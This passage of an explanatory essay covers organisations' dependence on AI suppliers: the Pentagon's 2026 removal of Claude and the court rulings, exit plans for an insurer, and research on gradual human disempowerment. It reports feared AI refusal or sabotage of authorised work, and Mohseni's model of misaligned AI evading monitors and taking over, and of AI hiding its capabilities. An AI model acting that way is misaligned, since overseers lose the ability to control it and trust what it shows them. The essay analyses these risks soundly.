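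The Act doesn't entitle the insurer to a model that behaves like the old one. The insurer can take its claim files and prompts, but Article 25, as reproduced by DATUREX, lets a provider protect its trade secrets by withholding data about the internal workings of its service. A two-month notice period is also little help to a customer whose supplier has just disappeared.

United States federal agencies buy AI under memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House's budget office. To keep agencies from depending on a single supplier, the memorandum tells them to "pay careful attention to vendor sourcing, data portability and long-term interoperability", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*.

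The memorandum guides agencies and gives private companies no rights. It covers AI systems and services that agencies buy, but not AI used in national security systems, so it did not apply to the Pentagon's classified work with Anthropic's models.

### The order to stop using Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

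According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump directed every federal agency on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 1.

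Several civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An exit plan should begin with those steps, but the department gave this instruction three days after the order to leave.

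The government argued that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models".

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also submitted evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

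#### How hard Claude was to remove

Claude was part of Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that US forces use to analyse intelligence and identify targets. Maven had "tens of thousands" of users by 2024, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. In March, CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Maven relied on prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

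Military Times reported that some staff went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Excel. Some military users delayed the change, and others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that everything in Maven had moved months earlier. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In March, an IT contractor had told Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

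On October 5, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks past the six-month limit, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that several people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, unless he meant only some of Maven's functions. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, and Michael was defending his own department's work.

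Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has an interest in that being true. Even so, seven months is quick for a system of this size if certification normally takes 12 to 18 months. The public accounts don't show how much of the usual checking the department shortened.

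Michael conceded that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. But a new model does not by itself restore productivity. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's general AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox.

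#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently under the other law. It refused to suspend the designation on April 8 and upheld it on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The majority held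 that a supplier can be a risk under this law without any bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other business. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably grant the request. Relations may be improving outside court. President Trump met Anthropic's chief executive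 twice in the week before the October statement, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which cites the BBC.

A favourable ruling can come too late to prevent an abrupt exit. Judge Lin's first order came four weeks after the president's, by which time several agencies had stopped using Claude. The president's order also affected companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to continue work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

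### The insurer's exit, step by step

The insurer can complete the first four steps below years before it leaves. It should also rehearse the fifth, because a sudden exit may leave no time to run two models side by side.

1. List every function that depends on the model. Invoices and access logs will reveal uses that managers have forgotten. The list should include models inside software from other companies, and programs that staff wrote with the model's help.
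2. Rank the functions by how long each could stop before the damage became unacceptable.
3. Name a substitute for each function. It can be another model, an older program, people or nothing at all.
4. Test the substitute on saved cases, such as 300 old claims for which experienced staff have agreed on the right answer. If the insurer used the old model's answers as the standard, the substitute would lose marks for correcting its mistakes. Staff should adjust the prompts on other claims, so that the 300 remain a fair test.
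5. Run both models in parallel on new claims, but let only one of them trigger payments. If they disagree on 6% of a month's claims, staff have 600 cases to settle, which takes 200 hours at 20 minutes each.
6. Switch in stages, perhaps starting with 5% of the small claims. Keep the old prompts and settings in case the new model fails or the insurer wants to return.
7. Revoke the old supplier's access to every database, and cancel its keys and the staff's logins. PocketOS lost its database through a key that an agent found in an unrelated file, so the search for keys should be thorough.
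8. Confirm deletion. The insurer first retrieves the records it must keep by law, then asks for written confirmation that covers backups and any model trained on its data. It can't check this from outside, but it can hold the supplier to a written statement.

An exit plan also needs to name someone with the authority to start it. In a template from Orbiq, a compliance vendor, the first step in carrying out the plan is to declare the exit. If no one is named, managers may spend the first days hoping that the supplier recovers.

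For the insurer, the first three steps might produce this table:

| Function | Tolerable interruption | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Answering stranded drivers | Minutes | Staff on the phone |
| Checking claims | Two working days | Another supplier's model |
| Flagging suspected fraud | One week | The older program that the model replaced |
| Summarising meetings | No limit | None |

Claims matter most because of their number. If no substitute model is ready and each claim takes a person 20 minutes:

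10,000 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 3,333 staff hours a month

3,333 ÷ 160 ≈ 21 full-time people

The insurer is unlikely to have 21 trained people available. If it could spare five, they would check 2,400 claims a month and the backlog would grow by 7,600 a month. After three months, 22,800 customers would be waiting. New staff could help only once they had been trained and given access to the claims system.

### What a second supplier is worth

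At €40 an hour, checking a month's claims by hand would cost about €133,000. The insurer could prepare in one of three ways, again with invented figures:

| Preparation | Cost per year | Months without a working substitute | Staff cost of a sudden exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 3 | €400,000 |
| A substitute tested twice a year | €10,000 | 1 | €133,000 |
| A second supplier already handling some of the claims | €60,000 | 0 | €0 |

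Each extra expense pays for itself if a sudden exit is likely enough:

testing twice a year: €10,000 ÷ (€400,000 − €133,000) ≈ 4% a year

moving from testing to a second supplier: €50,000 ÷ €133,000 ≈ 38% a year

Testing would be worth its cost even if the insurer expected only one sudden exit in 25 years, a 4% chance each year. On staff costs alone, the second supplier would be hard to justify, because the insurer would need to expect a sudden exit more than once every three years for it to be worth the money.

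But the staff costs are based on the insurer finding 21 people at once. A month without a substitute would also far exceed the two working days it can tolerate, and would be hard to reconcile with DORA's requirement to leave without disruption. So the insurer should probably pay for the second supplier for claims, even though the calculation is unfavourable, and look for a contract with a low minimum fee. It may recover part of the cost by getting a better price from its main supplier, which now knows that the insurer could leave.

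A second supplier is not worth paying for when the work can wait or staff can easily do it by hand. It also makes little sense for a trial project that will end in a few months. For very sensitive records, giving a second company access may be a bigger risk than a delay. A second supplier adds little protection if it resells the first one's model or uses the same data centre. Even separate companies can fail at the same time, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in September 2026.

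An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids some of these problems because no supplier can withdraw the insurer's copy. The insurer could store one and rent computers only for tests and emergencies. It would need staff who know how to run the model safely, and the model might do worse on difficult claims when tested on the saved cases. If the model passes, it could be the cheapest standby for a function with a steady workload. It would not protect the insurer against a government ban on that particular model.

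### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

A plan can satisfy a lawyer and still be useless to the people who have to carry it out. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, which relays the views of the compliance company Copla, warns that a service can be "perfectly legal to terminate and still be operationally immovable". Copla profits from this worry, but the following signs are easy to check:

- The plan consists mainly of a termination clause and a notice period.
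- It names a substitute that nobody has tried on the organisation's own cases, or that someone last tried before either supplier changed its model.
- The only copies of the prompts and saved cases are in the old supplier's service.
- It relies on "manual processing" without giving the number of people or their names.
- The timetable assumes that the supplier will help, although one of the listed reasons for leaving is its bankruptcy.
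- The new system would need a security approval, and nobody has asked how long that takes.
- The person who would start the exit doesn't know that it is their job.

A drill gives better evidence than a written exit plan. The insurer could cut off the claims model for half a working day, when about 250 claims would normally arrive, and warn only the people who need to know in order to keep customers safe. Suppose the substitute takes 50 minutes to start and completes 180 claims. The insurer has then handled 72% of its normal load on a first attempt, and it can investigate what caused the delay.

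Staff should check a sample of those 180 claims, since a substitute can work quickly and still make mistakes. They should also record everything else that stopped during the drill. For example, if the program that writes letters to customers also failed, somebody had connected it to the model without adding it to the list.

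## Dependence that no single user can leave

Without a substitute model, the insurer would need 21 extra people to check its claims by hand. It can hire them only if other companies still train and employ claims handlers. If every insurer in the region has switched to AI, there may be nobody to hire, even though each company is free to stop using AI.

Hanna has a similar problem. If she gave up her assistant for good, she would compete with translators who deliver sooner and charge less. The agency that used to supply stand-ins may have closed, and so may the university course that trained them. Even if she keeps up her own skill with an hour's practice a month, she can't keep a university course open by herself.

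### Ten insurers and one pool of staff

Suppose ten insurers each employ 21 claims handlers. Together the handlers form a pool that any insurer can borrow or recruit from in an emergency. An insurer that switches to AI saves €600,000 a year after paying for the model, but its handlers leave for other work and the pool shrinks by a tenth.

Once every ten years, on average, a long failure hits all the AI suppliers together. Each missing tenth of the pool then costs every insurer another €1 million in late payments, fines and lost customers. Insurers that kept their handlers suffer too, because the others try to hire them away. Each switch therefore adds an expected 0.1 × €1,000,000 = €100,000 a year to every insurer's costs, and the yearly result for an insurer that has switched is:

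€600,000 − €100,000 × number of insurers that have switched

| Insurers that have switched | Result for each that has switched | Result for each that has not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | €0 |
| 1 | +€500,000 | −€100,000 |
| 5 | +€100,000 | −€500,000 |
| 10 | −€400,000 | – |

An insurer is €500,000 a year better off if it switches from human staff to AI, whatever the others do. But once all ten have switched, each is €400,000 a year worse off than at the start. No insurer goes back, because one that did so alone would be €900,000 a year worse off than at the start. The accounts show little sign of this, because every insurer records the full saving in the nine years out of ten without a failure.

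The result depends on the invented numbers. If each missing tenth cost €500,000 in a failure, all ten insurers would be €100,000 better off, and losing the pool might be acceptable.

AI companies describe a similar bind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves. They want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. A company that profits from a race has some reason to call it unavoidable, but the insurers' example shows that such a bind can be real.

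### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
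3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of influence in one can spread. For example, companies can use their wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

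Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses have had to attend to people both as workers and as customers. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

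All of this can happen without an AI that seeks power. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. The supply of human workers can also shrink before AI is ready to replace them. Once students expect AI to do most translation, they stop applying for Hanna's old course, even if AI still makes mistakes when translating safety warnings.

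Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid an income to people who had lost their wages, those people would depend on the government just when it needed them less.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. A country that adopted such limits alone could also fall behind others. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

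### Objections from ownership and from history

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes published online, finds the economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument unconvincing. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. A few people would then likely hold extreme power, which is a different danger from everyone losing power.

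The notes also argue that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies are unlikely to let themselves be pushed aside. There are only dozens of them, so they could coordinate, and truthful AI could warn them of what was coming. A gradual process would also leave time to respond. The author guesses that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI (AI that does what people want) is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

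This objection is strong against the sixth step but weaker against the third. Someone who owns as little capital as Hanna loses her influence either way. Owners also rely on courts and police to protect their property, and the argument is partly about whether those institutions will keep serving people. A slow process helps only if somebody can act for the whole group. The ten insurers could watch their pool shrink for years without any one of them gaining by stopping.

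Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the scenario's feedback loops make matters worse, whereas in the history of technology people have also organised, resisted and changed course. Countries may adopt AI at different speeds, and the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

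That makes a smooth decline less plausible and suggests that the insurers' staff, customers or regulators might step in. Their opposition can still come too late if the handlers left years ago. Jedlička aims to widen the range of possible futures and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

### What happens when AI no longer needs people

Some economists and company heads hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope with a model in which people and AI bargain over one unit of resources.

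The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. The share that people need in order to be as well off as before AI is *x*. In Mohseni's main example *x* is one third, because AI makes resources in human hands three times as productive. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most what their help adds to its output, which is 1 − θ. Trade can therefore leave both sides better off only if:

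1 − θ > *x*

With *x* at one third, the condition fails once the AI can produce two thirds of its output without people. The condition doesn't include the AI's capability, so a very capable AI that needs people still has a reason to pay them. But even when the condition holds, bargaining guarantees people only what they would have without a deal, which may be less than they had before AI.

People have a second source of leverage if they can impose costs on the AI. Mohseni measures this as γ, the output they could make it lose as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. The requirement for an acceptable deal then becomes:

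1 − θ + γ > *x*

Suppose people could destroy 50 units of output and the AI could produce 100. Then γ is 0.5, which gives people enough leverage even if the AI doesn't need them at all. If the AI's potential output grew to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 50 units, γ would fall to 0.05 and they would no longer have enough leverage.

Once people have lost both kinds of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about their welfare. If its goals are insatiable, meaning that more capability always makes extra resources more valuable to it, the level of care required approaches perfect alignment.

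Another theorem concerns whether such care would last. AI versions that leave resources to people grow more slowly than versions that keep everything, unless someone penalises those that keep everything. If the caring versions leave a third to people and monitors catch half of the versions that keep everything, the penalty has to take more than two thirds of the resources of each version caught (0.5 × ⅔ = ⅓). If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, misaligned versions can take over once they are common enough.

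Mohseni also shows that people may halt AI development even when both they and the AI would gain from continuing, because an AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep the current terms. And if people halt every AI that appears highly capable, even an aligned AI has a reason to hide what it can do.

Suppliers have leverage only if the AI can't replace them with others. The insurers' handlers would have little, since each can do the others' work. A small group that controlled the supply of chips would have a lot, but everyone else would then depend on how that group treated them.

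Mohseni advises people to monitor AI's capabilities and how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still requires human work. They should also preserve their ability to harm AI's interests, because that will be their only leverage once AI stops depending on them. Binding commitments are worth making early, while people can still refuse to continue.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The first theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. An AI that doesn't need people, care about them or fear them has no reason to give them anything. So the conclusion depends mostly on whether AI will become like this, which Mohseni assumes. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, or robots can't run the whole supply chain for computing, AI may continue to need people.

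Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Trade alone kept people as well off as before in 36.8% of them. The share was 99.6% where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the harm conflict would do to people were all low, and 4.1% where all three were high. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities.

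The claim about near-perfect alignment depends on the AI having insatiable goals. About 42% of the combinations required an alignment score of at least 0.9 out of 1 when the value of resources to the AI grew with its capability, but none did when that value didn't grow. In that case, people would still need some alignment once they had lost their leverage, but much less.

For people to end up worse off than before AI, they must also lose something when cooperation breaks down. Mohseni accepts that an AI that left them alone would not harm them, but expects one with insatiable goals to compete for land, energy and materials. People who can return to human work lose less in a breakdown and can hold out for better terms. If an industry has no trained staff left, its threat to switch off its AI won't be very convincing.

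The model also applies if AI remains a tool with no will of its own. The other party is then whoever controls the AI, and alignment means how much those people care about everyone else. So the theorems are also relevant to the concentration of power that the critics of Kulveit and colleagues consider more likely.

### The dispute of November 2026

Companies publicly disagreed about handing decisions to AI in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will and should safely hand some authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep control. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this portrayal and said the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

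Rivals had already objected to the idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who wrote on November 22 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice" would be a terrible sales pitch.

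Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that autocracy would not be worth the loss of self-determination even if it made better or faster decisions, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

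Amodei also distinguished governing from doing tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he saw risks in automating tasks too. Some uses might have to slow down so that workers can adapt, and Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to build its own successors safely without human supervision. He accused other companies of praising human agency while selling more and more automation.

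The Straits Times contrasted this with his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI would lead and give people orders, and in February he told The New York Times that he wanted AI to take over where lives and safety were at stake. The February remark could fit his distinction between tasks and government, and predicting that AI would lead doesn't mean he recommended it.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't address the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people can lose control without anyone choosing to give it up. The ten insurers each automated a task, and the region ended up with no claims handlers even though none of them had decided that it should.

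### Britain's call for an agreement

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI. He cited a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute said it believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times quoted the letter in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

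10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should have confidence that AI is used for good. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails at its summit in November 2027.

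An international agreement suits a problem that no country can solve alone, but countries that stayed out would keep the advantage of moving faster. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Britain had not joined a Norwegian and Finnish initiative for global rules that more than 20 countries supported, though Burnham said his plan would incorporate such efforts.

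The four guardrails also don't include keeping people able to do the work once they have stopped the AI, though stepping in requires that ability.

### Keeping a way back

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break possible catastrophes into steps and ask what could still interrupt each one. In their account of permanent disempowerment, people first transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not cause permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The analysis gives no probabilities, but it offers a practical way to assess any task handed to AI, by asking whether people could actually take it back.

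*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) treats reversibility as a design principle and an engineering requirement for AI that acts in the world. In Chakraborty's simulations, well-governed cooperation between people and AI was stable, while too little or too much governance could lead to domination, lock-in or stifled development. This is more hopeful than Mohseni's result, largely because Chakraborty's model includes governance as a stabilising force. Mohseni asks whether people could still enforce such governance once AI no longer depended on them.

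To be able to go back, the ten insurers would need a fallback that doesn't share the AI's suppliers or data centres, people who still practise the work, and a tested way to switch over. Suppose each insurer could pay €300,000 a year to keep its tenth of the pool practising. All ten could then use AI and still be €300,000 a year better off than before they switched. But any insurer that refused to pay would save €300,000 and lose only €100,000 because its tenth was missing, so a regulator would have to make the payment compulsory.

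The regulator would also have to test the industry as a whole. Each of the ten insurers may have a sound exit plan that relies on the same temporary staffing agency, which has 30 trained handlers. If each insurer needs 21 handlers, any one of them will pass a drill on its own. If all ten lost their AI on the same day, they would need 210, and the agency could supply about 14% of them.

The regulator can discover this by adding up the plans before anyone switches off an AI system. It can then run a drill with several insurers at once and check how many claims they settle correctly. It should count only handlers who have checked claims by hand in the past year. It should repeat the count every year, because some of the 30 will retire and there may be nobody in training to replace them.
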